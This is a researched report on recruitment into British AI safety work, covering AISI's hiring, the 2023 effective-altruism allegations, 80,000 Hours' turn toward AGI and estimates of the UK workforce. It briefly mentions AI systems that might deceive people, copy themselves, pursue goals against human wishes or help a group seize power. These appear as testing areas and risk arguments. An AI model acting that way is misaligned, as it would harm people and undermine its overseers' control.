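The civil service normally has to appoint people by fair and open competition. The law lets its regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that AI researchers expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. In 2024 the Commission began a pilot, which it later expanded, that let AISI appoint a small number of people within agreed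 limits on the type of job and the method of selection.

One early advertisement from the AI Safety Institute (AISI) describes a post of 12 to 24 months as "Temporary (not fair and open)". Anybody could see the advertisement, so the process was more open than the label suggests, but fast hiring under an exception still gives managers more freedom to choose people they or their friends already know. The Civil Service Commission required technical and behavioural interviews, monitored the appointments and published the senior ones. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes a research engineer and a technical engagement lead, each appointed for two years. It gives their names and roles but not their previous employers, so it doesn't show whether AISI favoured any particular network.

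The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. Candidates for its other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules, and those jobs pay much less. One post supporting AISI's engineers offered £44,195 to £48,620 in London. AISI was a less unusual employer for politics graduates than for machine learning researchers.

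### Where the senior staff came from

The table below covers 13 people. They are AISI's chair, directors, research directors and other chief officers for whom a public record was available, and the staff the taskforce introduced by name in its first months. The table sorts them by their most recent relevant post in government reports, AISI's website or The Star. It leaves out the advisory board and people on loan from partner organisations.

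| Previous post | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 4 | Rajkumar (science department), Ollie Ilott (Downing Street), Adam Beaumont (the intelligence agency GCHQ), Henry de Zoete (prime minister's AI adviser) |
| AI company | 3 | Jade Leung (OpenAI), Irving and Pawan Mudigonda (both Google DeepMind) |
| University | 3 | Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield (Oxford), David Krueger (Cambridge) |
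| Investment or another organisation | 2 | Hogarth (investor), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence, which tests AI for social harms) |
| Organisation founded by the EA movement | 0 | |
| Not documented | 1 | Nate Burnikell, at AISI since it began |

The zero is misleading because the table lists only one job for each person. Leung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford before she went to OpenAI. Krueger had been an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute and a contact for people whom 80,000 Hours advised. At least two of the 13 had earlier ties to the organisations through which people moved from effective altruism into AI safety. There may be more, since most of the official biographies are only a line or two long.

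Irving, by contrast, had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the official accounts don't connect his career to a student group, an 80,000 Hours adviser or a fellowship. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said Rajkumar had paused a doctorate to join the department in April 2023, and credited him with materially influencing the government's investment in AI safety. When he left in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* said he had spent two years in government, so he may have advised it before April 2023. Neither account mentions a background in effective altruism.

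Less is public about the researchers below them. The taskforce said in its first report that its recruits had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy had funded the last three. The taskforce didn't say how many people came from each organisation, so the list doesn't show what share of recruits came from those three.

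AISI has also recruited where people from the movement look for work. 80,000 Hours' *UK Government, AI Security Institute* page lists six open roles beside its article on preventing an AI catastrophe, and the movement's *Opportunities Board* advertised the engineering support post. AISI's recruiters attend conferences and keep up a presence "in the AI safety community", though according to the same advertisement, they should also look for people in AI companies, startups and other sectors. Former fellows of GovAI and ERA have gone to work at AISI, so some people did take this route, but the job boards don't show how many.

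### The allegations of autumn 2023

Shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two news organisations warned about who was shaping the government's AI policy. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* describes a Politico story about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda. The Citizens, a non-profit group of journalists, alleged that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and included several adherents of effective altruism. The group argued that the summit would discuss a distant catastrophe instead of biased algorithms, monopolies and disinformation because of the influence of technology companies and effective altruism.

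The Citizens gave evidence about four people, but only two of the cases concerned effective altruism. The other two, those of Matt Clifford and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, were about links to companies. Google, for example, had given several million dollars to Bengio's institute in Montreal.

One of the taskforce's advisers was Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher who had publicly supported effective altruism for years. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, he worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, and the taskforce had chosen its testing team as a partner. These ties are good evidence of a close circle, and they raise a fair question about how the taskforce chose its partners when one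 of its advisers ran a candidate organisation.

But Christiano was an outside adviser, not a member of staff. The advisory board had seven members when the taskforce announced it, and The Citizens examined three of them. The other four were the director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The movement doesn't appear to have controlled a board with three security officials and one known effective altruist.

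The other was Krueger. The Citizens listed grants to him from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and smaller funders, totalling about $2.3 million, and noted his mentoring for 80,000 Hours. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money, which could mislead readers, since research grants of this size normally pay for students, staff and computing. The grants show that the movement's donors valued his research, but they are much weaker evidence of what he believed. He had returned to academic work and advocacy by February 2024, after about six months.

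The Citizens published too early to cover Irving, and did not discuss Gal, the research director, or Rajkumar and Ilott, who were doing much of the work of building the taskforce. Leung's appointment, announced on 30 October, would have supported The Citizens' case better than Krueger's appointment, because Leung had worked at GovAI and later became AISI's chief technology officer.

The science department said publicly that all appointments would follow its normal conflicts of interest policy and the standard restrictions on jobs taken after leaving government, but it did not respond when Byline Times asked what its rules on conflicts meant in practice. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026, so selling was costly. The sale dealt with his financial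 interest, but the complaint about effective altruism was mostly about ideas and friendships, which the department's rules didn't cover.

### Route, belief and influence

The allegations combined three claims that need different evidence: that staff had entered AI safety through the movement's organisations, that they shared its beliefs, and that they influenced what ministers decided. A list of previous jobs can establish only the first, and even a whole team of believers might have no effect on ministers' decisions.

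The first claim is true of some people at AISI. Leung is the clearest senior example, and there are probably others among the recruits from Redwood and similar groups.

It is harder to establish who believed in effective altruism, partly because fear of advanced AI is much more common. Before his appointment, Hogarth had warned that AGI could bring the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race", according to the forum post *UK PM $125M for AI safety*. He was an investor picked by Sunak's government, and he had reached that view without a student fellowship.

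In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that competition pushed companies to put speed before caution. Safety work inside a company also helped to speed up AI, which he found "uneasy to live in day to day". He expected to have more impact at AISI because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed. 80,000 Hours had long advised people to ask where one more person would add most, but people outside effective altruism might reason the same way, and Irving didn't mention the movement. Leung gave a more political reason in TIME's *Jade Leung*. She wanted a body that represents the public, outside the companies building AI, to make decisions about it.

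The claim about policy has the weakest support, mainly because Gal, Krueger, Leung and Irving arrived too late to have caused the decisions to provide £100 million and hold a global conference. Hogarth had already mentioned both in his first appeal for staff. Sunak has traced the institute to a meeting in 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. He was describing his own achievement three years later, but if his account is accurate, it supports The Citizens' complaint about technology companies more than their complaint about effective altruism.

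The movement could have influenced policy earlier and less directly. GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had been putting experts in touch with officials for several years, and their arguments may have made ministers more receptive to what the company heads told them. Testing this would require ministers' papers or officials' recollections, which The Citizens did not provide.

Staff could also have shaped the work once they arrived. In early 2024 AISI was testing four things: whether AI systems could help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks; how they affected individuals and society; whether they could act on their own, deceive people or copy themselves; and how strong companies' safeguards were. The third was closest to the movement's particular worries, while security agencies had their own reasons to care about the first. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and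 a prominent critic of predictions of AI doom, welcomed the institute because he hoped it would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations".

Ministers gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) little power. In May 2024 Hogarth defended the lack of new legislation, writing in AISI's *Fourth progress report* that premature or overly broad regulation could damage innovation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI still can't compel companies to hand over their models and depends on their goodwill. People who expected AI to threaten human survival would probably have wanted something stronger.

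### After the change of name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He gave it a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, took this to mean that AISI had also stopped studying other effects on society and no longer appeared to focus on the risk of losing control of AI. That reading has not held up, as AISI's website still lists alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience among its research areas.

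AISI did drop its work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that this could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. Kyle's department replied, in the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute*, that other programmes were handling bias and that AISI should concentrate on the most serious risks. The change brought AISI's remit closer to what The Citizens had complained about in 2023, but the minister responsible spoke of crime, national security and economic growth rather than future generations.

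There is little sign that the new name changed how AISI hired researchers. It kept the same form of pay and continued to make temporary appointments by exception. It still appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board, and its 2026 advertisement for a head of talent used the old name. More security work could gradually change who it hires, because the stricter levels of vetting usually require two to ten years' residence in Britain, which would rule out many foreign researchers. AISI hasn't published figures that would show whether this has happened.

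The leadership has changed more, though mostly long after the renaming. Irving and Gal have left. Beaumont served as interim director, and de Zoete now has the job. In September 2026 Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also advises a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, which is separate from the taskforce Hogarth set up. Ilott, the civil servant who ran that earlier taskforce, heads the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

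## 80,000 Hours grows and narrows to advanced AI, 2021 to 2026

80,000 Hours grew from about 15 staff in 2020 to 50 by early 2026, and its advising calls rose from 284 in 2020 to 1,317 in 2024. Over the same years it went from ranking AI first among many problems to putting almost all its new work into AI. Someone in Britain who asked it for advice in 2026 found a larger organisation than Nick Robinson or Ben Garfinkel had known, and one that promoted a narrower range of careers.

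### Where the money went

80,000 Hours gave these worldwide figures in its review of 2023 to mid-2025:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ million | 3.15 | 3.41 | 6.66 | 9.09 | 10.38 |
| Staff, full-time equivalent | 15 | 16 | 24 | 34 | 37 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Jobs listed on the job board | 1,820 | 3,212 | 4,317 | 5,210 | 5,498 |
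| Website visits, million | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Until 2022 the advice grew faster than the spending. Over the next two years, spending rose by 56% while the number of calls fell by 7%. Much of the extra money went on finding an audience. Marketing cost about $3 million in 2024, and newsletter subscribers doubled in two years to 563,000. Adverts also explain part of the tenfold rise in applications for advice since 2020. But in the spring of 2025 the staff concluded that the adverts weren't attracting especially promising people as cheaply as they wanted, and planned to cut marketing to about $1 million a year.

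Calls also became harder to get, falling from one for every three applications in 2020 to one for every seven in 2024.

A reader of 80,000 Hours' summary on the EA Forum divided the organisation's costs by the hours people spent on its articles, podcasts and videos, and got $15 an hour for 2022 and $18 for 2024. The calculation is a little unfair because the same budget also paid for advising and the job board, which those hours leave out.

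80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025 lists 50 staff. Twenty worked on the podcast, videos, website and marketing, 12 on advising, headhunting and the job board, and 18 in operations and the chief executive's office. In May 2026, a commenter on the EA Forum asked why the organisation was still so small after 15 years. A staff member replied that it had probably been a mistake not to grow earlier. They said 80,000 Hours had been too attached to hiring slowly, and several changes of chief executive had made recruitment harder.

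By then 80,000 Hours itself paid fairly well in London. In August 2026 De Santis, a member of its staff, advertised jobs there for headhunters at £84,000 to £109,000, with no recruiting experience required. The lower figure is almost the same as the AI Security Institute's lowest pay for researchers.

### The decision of March 2025

*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explained why 80,000 Hours would put its new effort into helping people work on the arrival of AGI. Given the resources going into AI development and the speed of recent progress, its staff thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have guessed five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people who started soon could help shape them. 80,000 Hours already had the audience and services to move people into the field.

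AI had topped 80,000 Hours' list of problems since 2016 and stayed there, but the staff would now do less other work. They would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, spend less time building the effective altruism movement, and probably publish no new articles on subjects other than AI for the foreseeable future. They would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, rather than by how closely it concerned AI, so preventing engineered pandemics still counted where advanced AI made them more likely.

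80,000 Hours kept its old articles online. In September 2026 the menu on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* linked prominently to AI careers but still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems. The staff had removed "meta" problems, such as building the movement, which had been near the top of the earliest ranking.

Advising and the job board needed less change than the articles. Advisers already favoured people interested in AI, and listing a job in global health takes little time away from listing one in AI safety, whereas a writer working on a global health article could have been writing about AI.

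- **Job board.** Staff gave the most important AI jobs more prominent labels and tested new ways of sorting the list. They kept adding jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but with a higher bar and more reliance on outside evaluators, and accepted that they might miss newer organisations.
- **Advising.** Staff became choosier about applicants, which they said cut the number of calls by about 20%, and began approaching people who could contribute to AI safety soon. They also built a chatbot to help people prepare for a call.
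- **Video.** A new YouTube channel, *AI in Context*, opened in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about the *AI 2027* scenario. The film had more than 10 million views by May 2026.

Michelle Hutchinson, who had worked out how to register the original Oxford charity, was running the advising team when the change happened. She then moved to the podcast, which staff wanted to expand to as many as three episodes a week.

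### The 2026 strategy and the book

By May 2026, 80,000 Hours had set out its reasons more fully. It argued that AI progress was still rapid and that AI systems would probably be able to do most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, possibly much sooner. It warned that such systems could help a small group seize power or design weapons, or could pursue their own goals against human wishes, and that the worst outcomes included extinction. It also said that only a few thousand people were working on the problem and that there was still time to influence the rules.

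Apart from the forecast, this is the 2016 argument from scale, neglectedness and solvability. The neglectedness part is now weaker, because a few thousand people is roughly thirty times Robert Wiblin's early count of fewer than 100. Under the 2016 scoring rules, in which two points stand for a factor of ten, a field with thirty times the resources loses about three points. AI's lead of six to eight points over health in poor countries would fall to between three and five if nothing else had changed. The staff think other things have changed, since the danger looks closer and they now take more kinds of AI catastrophe seriously.

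The strategy also commits staff to being "cause-neutral", meaning that they would change their priorities and activities if they no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. The commitment seems sincere, but it would be hard to act on. In 2025 they said they would need a fairly strong reason to change course, such as new information about AI's likely path or their own effectiveness, but they gave no figures. They had also stopped most of their research into other problems, so they would have to rely on outsiders to notice if one of those had become more pressing than AI.

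The new edition of the career guide is the largest exception to the narrowing. 80,000 Hours already had a contract with Penguin Random House and a nearly finished text, and it went ahead because a book in ordinary shops would reach more people. It scheduled publication for late May 2026. Most of the book is still about finding a fulfilling career that does good, but it has two new chapters on AI, one on its effects on the job market and one on why the staff consider it society's most pressing issue.

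### What the services achieved

80,000 Hours has published less detailed evidence of its results as it has grown. In 2018 the staff published pages of ratings and worked examples, which let Ajeya Cotra and others find errors in them. The review of 2023 to mid-2025 was minimal because 80,000 Hours wasn't raising money at the time, and the staff warned that its brevity made it more positive than a longer review would have been. According to 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews*, short updates every six months have now replaced the long reviews.

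80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service in 2023, because it knew many more candidates than before and because a service that fills jobs quickly is more useful if AGI may come soon. An employer describes a job, and the headhunters send back a list of people who might suit it. They don't try to persuade candidates or assess them.

By the time of the 2025 review, 80,000 Hours had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements that a search had affected, about one for every 20 searches. A search used to take two to five hours, so 20 would take 40 to 100 hours of staff time, which is little time to spend on one good appointment. The true number of placements is probably higher, because more than half the searches took place in 2025 and many employers would not have finished hiring.

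In April 2025 the headhunters introduced an AI system that cut their own work to as little as five minutes a search, and they were soon delivering far more lists. But by the end of the year they had decided that a few excellent searches for the best employers were more valuable than many good ones, and had gone back to putting more human effort into each. De Santis later reported that they had placed more than 40 people since 2025 and run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. She also wrote that about half of the people hired for these jobs had never been in the database of 16,000 candidates.

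The staff said 15 of the placements filled jobs that would probably have gone unfilled otherwise. Their evidence was that the employer had not been considering the person, who had not applied by another route. This is better evidence than recruits' reports of how grateful they feel, because the employer can check it. But it shows only that the headhunters found that candidate. Without them, the employer might have hired its second choice, who might have been nearly as good.

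The job board reaches many more people, but the evidence about each of them is weaker. Staff knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through it in 2024, when visitors clicked on vacancies 961,519 times. They later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements. Only 45 gave usable answers about applicant quality, and people from the job board made up 20.8% of the top candidates at those organisations. The typical employer rated the board 8 out of 10, the same as the year before, but weak applications had increased.

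If the 20.8% is right, the board matters a good deal to these employers. The figure is uncertain because employers with good results to report may have been more likely to answer, and each employer had to judge who counted as a top candidate. The placements include fellowships, volunteering and contract work as well as permanent jobs. Some of these people would also have seen the vacancy elsewhere, since the movement has other job boards and employers advertise their own vacancies. But 80,000 Hours thinks its count of placements could be up to three times too low, because people take a long time to find jobs and often don't report them.

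Advising is 80,000 Hours' most expensive service per person, but the only measure of it in the recent reviews is a satisfaction score. In 2024, people rated their calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness on average. That is a good score, but it doesn't show whether the calls changed people's careers.

The reviews give worldwide totals for calls, searches and placements, with no separate figures for Britain. 80,000 Hours aims at English speakers everywhere, and although it prefers to base its advisers in London, the people they advise may live elsewhere. The 24 and 181 placements therefore can't be used to estimate how many people 80,000 Hours has brought into AI safety in Britain.

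### The loss of a general introduction

The most detailed reply to 80,000 Hours' announcement on the EA Forum came from a reader called Rocky, who found the new direction convincing but was sad to see the old organisation go. Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years building trust and a high search ranking, which smaller projects couldn't quickly replace. Rocky would have kept the name for advice on many causes and launched the AI work under another. Rocky also argued that even if AGI were five years away, the world would still need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics, including some who didn't accept the forecast.

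A student made the same point from experience. They had planned to practise medicine but turned to biosecurity after finding the long list of problems on the 80,000 Hours website. They thought they would probably never have joined the movement if the site had pushed AI from the start. Other members replied that the movement had favoured AI for years and that saying so openly was better, since young people could then make up their own minds.

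80,000 Hours replied to Rocky that it might still set up a separate AI website. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and the site didn't convey how urgent it thought AI was. Readers who doubted the AI argument could keep using the older articles and the career guide. It pointed other readers to Probably Good, a careers service covering many causes, and to Animal Advocacy Careers.

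The best part of this reply is its honesty, since it would have been worse to keep presenting a general careers service while steering its most promising users towards AI. But the reply doesn't solve Rocky's problem. The staff were giving up general advice faster than anyone could replace it, and respondents to the 2024 EA Survey mentioned 80,000 Hours more often than any other influence when asked how they had become involved in effective altruism. Articles that nobody updates also become less useful each year. A student in Leeds who wants to work on malaria can still find advice on the site, but the staff will do little to improve it.

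### A forecast that moved

The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. Early in 2026 the staff changed this to "within the next decade". They explained that they still thought 2030 was plausible, but now considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. They gave neither period more than a 50% chance. The May strategy uses the later date of 2040 because the staff wanted a cautious figure that would keep the page from going out of date, not because they had changed their minds again.

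The new dates hardly affect the ranking, since AI already came first in 2016, when Wiblin thought human-level AI unlikely within 20 years. They matter more for the decision to drop other subjects, which was based on there being little time to act. They also affect career plans. Somebody starting a four-year doctorate in 2026 would finish too late to influence AGI if it arrived in 2030, but would have several years for research if it arrived in 2035. The staff accept that they are taking a bet, but a graduate who has left medicine because of the earlier forecast can't change back as easily as 80,000 Hours can revise its web pages.

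### Jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours has long listed jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which are trying to build the advanced AI it considers dangerous. The dispute over these listings matters in Britain because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI no longer deserved the movement's help. It had promised a team working on the control of very advanced AI a fifth of its computing power at the time, had provided nothing close to that, and had disbanded the team after its leader, Jan Leike, left. It had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Raemon accepted that a few people with a clear plan and a strong character might do some good there, but thought a public job board couldn't select for those qualities and would mostly send unprepared people.

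Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. He had already limited the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company wants to prevent the theft of its models, and that the world is safer if it succeeds.

That is a good argument for the security jobs, and Raemon didn't press the point. The safety research jobs are harder to defend, because a company can call almost any work "alignment". Raemon asked Barnes what would persuade him that such a job was fake. Barnes said he would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research for about a year, or that changed its stated aims to put less weight on safety. Raemon thought Barnes was trusting the job descriptions of a company that had broken its promises. Barnes's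 test is reasonable but slow, because the people he had sent to a team would have spent a year on the work by the time the team failed the test.

The argument returned in July 2025, when the *AI 2027* film brought a large new audience to the website. One critic, an academic who had worked with OpenAI staff on a report about trustworthy AI, followed the links from the film to the job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at AI companies. The critic said that many of the safety-minded people who joined OpenAI had since left, some of them feeling used. The critic also argued that sending the most idealistic graduates to companies had weakened university research, which could have produced independent critics and government advisers. The critic suggested putting the company jobs in a separate category, or asking people to read about the risks before they could see the listings.

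In an earlier dispute, 80,000 Hours had defended listing some non-safety jobs at these companies, arguing that they could be the best next step for some readers. By 2025 its staff said they did not list jobs developing the capabilities of the most advanced models, or any job they thought harmful overall. Another critic replied that if nobody can make superintelligent AI safe, safety research at these companies only makes them look responsible. Anyone who believes that should avoid the companies altogether. For everyone else, the academic's suggestions seem sensible and easy to adopt, because they would put off some people who hadn't thought about the risks while leaving the jobs open to those who had.

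When 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures in 2025, it split into a registered charity and a non-profit company. A staff member explained that the Charity Commission does not regard advice to someone considering a job at a profit-making company as clearly charitable. The charity therefore funds only work that is clearly charitable, and the company can do the rest.

### Criticism from two sides in 2026

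By September 2026 several members of the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology dangerous. The administration opposed AI regulation because it feared that rules would help China and hurt the stock market. Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider public worry about AI before it led to legislation. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

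Other critics complained that the movement was too friendly to the AI industry. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called Anthropic essentially an effective altruist organisation and predicted that its share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued that the movement was also too willing to hand the future over to AI.

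People do move between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research into the beliefs behind its priorities, announced in Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, that he would help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. If Torres is right about the money, 80,000 Hours could be recommending jobs at a company whose share price affects how much its own donors can give. Its public page about its donors could say which of them have a large stake in an AI company.

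In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) argued that the movement is much broader than its critics suppose. She pointed to about 340,000 lives saved through the charity evaluator GiveWell, and wrote that many members, even in AI safety, don't expect AI to kill everyone. Her defence is fair to the movement as a whole, but it helps 80,000 Hours less because the organisation chose to concentrate on advanced AI, the subject critics now attack.

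Among people who take 80,000 Hours' advice, the attacks probably matter most to those applying for government jobs in Washington, where a known connection with effective altruism could now count against them. British candidates for the AI Security Institute have less to fear from American officials, but some of GovAI's fellows work in Washington. 80,000 Hours still describes itself as part of the movement's "ecosystem", but says it acts on its own views and that most of its audience is outside the movement.

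Its recent writing is also hard to reconcile with the charge that it serves the companies. Wiblin (2026) wrote *Feel powerless about AI risk?* for the great majority of people, who can't switch to working on AI full time. He told them that politicians fear public opinion, and that the American government could easily stop the race to superintelligence if it made that its top priority.

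## What share of the British workforce came this way

Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of people working on AI safety in Britain about whether they are effective altruists or how they got into the field. Any estimate is therefore rough, and it depends heavily on what "came this way" means. On a broad definition, probably between a quarter and a half entered through an organisation or course that the movement founded, ran or mainly funded.

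### Surveys of AI safety researchers

The one project that calls itself a census is a recruitment tool. It invites everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI to fill in a form, now on 80,000 Hours' website. The answers go to organisations that are hiring and to people looking for a co-founder, so someone who is happy in their job has little reason to respond.

In early 2024 a technology company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 active members of the effective altruism movement. It found nearly all of them by posting on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, so it mostly missed researchers who read neither. It treated the two groups as separate populations so that it could compare them. When a reader pointed out that many people belong to both, the company replied that it had asked everyone how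 involved they were in alignment. The answers show how many of the effective altruists worked on alignment, but not what share of the alignment researchers were effective altruists. Of the two dozen employers and programmes the researchers named, the Future of Humanity Institute was the only well-known British one.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveys a wider group of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. It groups them by job into safety researchers, academics and people in industry, and reports how well they knew safety research and which arguments changed their minds. The results show what people in each job believe, but beliefs are a poor guide to how someone came to the job. Ian Hogarth, for example, already feared AGI when he was a technology investor.

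### The 2024 EA Survey

The movement's survey of its own members is much larger, with 2,078 participants. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* is one of several reports on it from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. About 29% of participants reached the survey through a direct email, 19% through 80,000 Hours and 15% through the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody has a list of the movement's members, so the researchers can't check how representative the respondents are. They suspect less committed members were less likely to respond.

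Respondents could select every factor that had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism, and they selected 3.7 on average. 80,000 Hours came first with 59%, ahead of personal contacts (45%), GiveWell (34%) and local or university groups (31%). The figure for 80,000 Hours was about 20% in 2014 and had already reached 58% in *EA Survey 2022*. Some of its lead comes from its own readers taking the survey. When the researchers excluded everyone 80,000 Hours had referred to the survey, its share fell to 53%, which was still the highest.

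Fewer people had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours (16%) than through personal contacts (18%). Among the newest members, about 25% had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours. The researchers also read 1,196 written answers about how people first heard of effective altruism. In 55% of them, the person had heard of it through outreach, such as an advert or a talk or book by a member. The rest mostly involved friends or ordinary news coverage.

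Respondents also named what had most improved their ability to do good over the previous 12 months. Personal contacts came first with 42%, while 80,000 Hours had 34%, counting its website, podcast, job board and one-to-one advice together, and the movement's conferences had 23%. Among the most engaged members, 61% named personal contacts, 36% named conferences and 32% named 80,000 Hours. Only 7% of this group named a one-to-one call with 80,000 Hours. In *EA Survey 2020*, 37% had named the 80,000 Hours website alone, but that question had no 12-month limit, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline.

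None of this gives the share of AI safety workers who came through the movement, because everyone in the sample already had some connection with it. The respondents include malaria donors, animal welfare campaigners and students. A DeepMind researcher who has never read an 80,000 Hours article would have no reason to take part. The same survey result could therefore fit very different shares of the workforce. Suppose 550 people work on AI safety in Britain, and 59% of the effective altruists among them credit 80,000 Hours. If 100 of the 550 are effective altruists, 80,000 Hours helped to involve 59 people, or 11% of the workforce. If 400 are, it helped to involve 236, or 43%.

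### Four things to count

People who argue about the movement's influence on British AI safety often have different groups in mind. At least four are worth counting separately:

- people who identify as effective altruists;
- people who entered the field through an organisation, course or fellowship that the movement founded, ran or mainly funded;
- people whose present employer gets most of its money from the movement's donors;
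- people who would not be working on AI safety at all without the movement's help.

The groups only partly overlap. A software engineer might take a free BlueDot course, get a job at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and never think of herself as an effective altruist. She would belong to the second group, and also to the fourth if she would otherwise have stayed in software. A colleague who took the Giving What We Can pledge as a student but came to AISI from an ordinary machine learning doctorate would belong only to the first.

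### How many people work on AI safety in Britain

The best public starting point is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists organisations worldwide and estimates how many full-time staff each has working on AI safety. Its author found the organisations with an AI search tool, then visited their websites. It estimates that about 600 people do technical work and 500 do policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Adding up the organisations based mainly in Britain gives about 287 people, or 26% of the world total.

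The list has gaps. A member of a Berkeley research group said the group had about 18 people on technical safety, but the list gave 10. He added that many academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation with "safety" in its name. The list counts 75 people at AISI, far fewer than AISI's own figures suggest. The estimates below therefore use newer figures where they exist, and otherwise assume that the field has grown since 2025 and that the list missed some people.

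| Employer | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AISI, policy, strategy and operations | 75 | 110 | 150 |
| AI companies | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Universities | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| Technical non-profits and small firms | 45 | 65 | 90 |
| Policy non-profits | 80 | 105 | 130 |
| Other government departments | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 385 | 550 | 730 |

The firmest figures are for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which says it has more than 100 technical staff and had about 250 staff in total in spring 2026. The low estimate assumes that half of the remaining 150 or so do general administration that any government body would need.

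Safety staff at the AI companies are harder to count. The 2025 list has 30 technical and 10 policy staff at Google DeepMind, some of whom may work abroad. DeepMind employs about 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, so 40 would be 2%. OpenAI's London research team had 30 people before its planned expansion, according to Bowden's *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (2026), but OpenAI hasn't said how many work on safety. The high figure of 100 allows for 80 at DeepMind and 20 at other companies. A much larger number seems unlikely, since Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) estimated that the people responsible for AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

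For universities, the list gives 15 people in David Krueger's group, which it places in Cambridge, three at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Someone who works at the Leverhulme Centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its staff, or about six people, study the governance of very advanced AI. With six for the Leverhulme Centre, the three figures add up to 24. The high estimate of 100 is a guess at how many academics the list missed.

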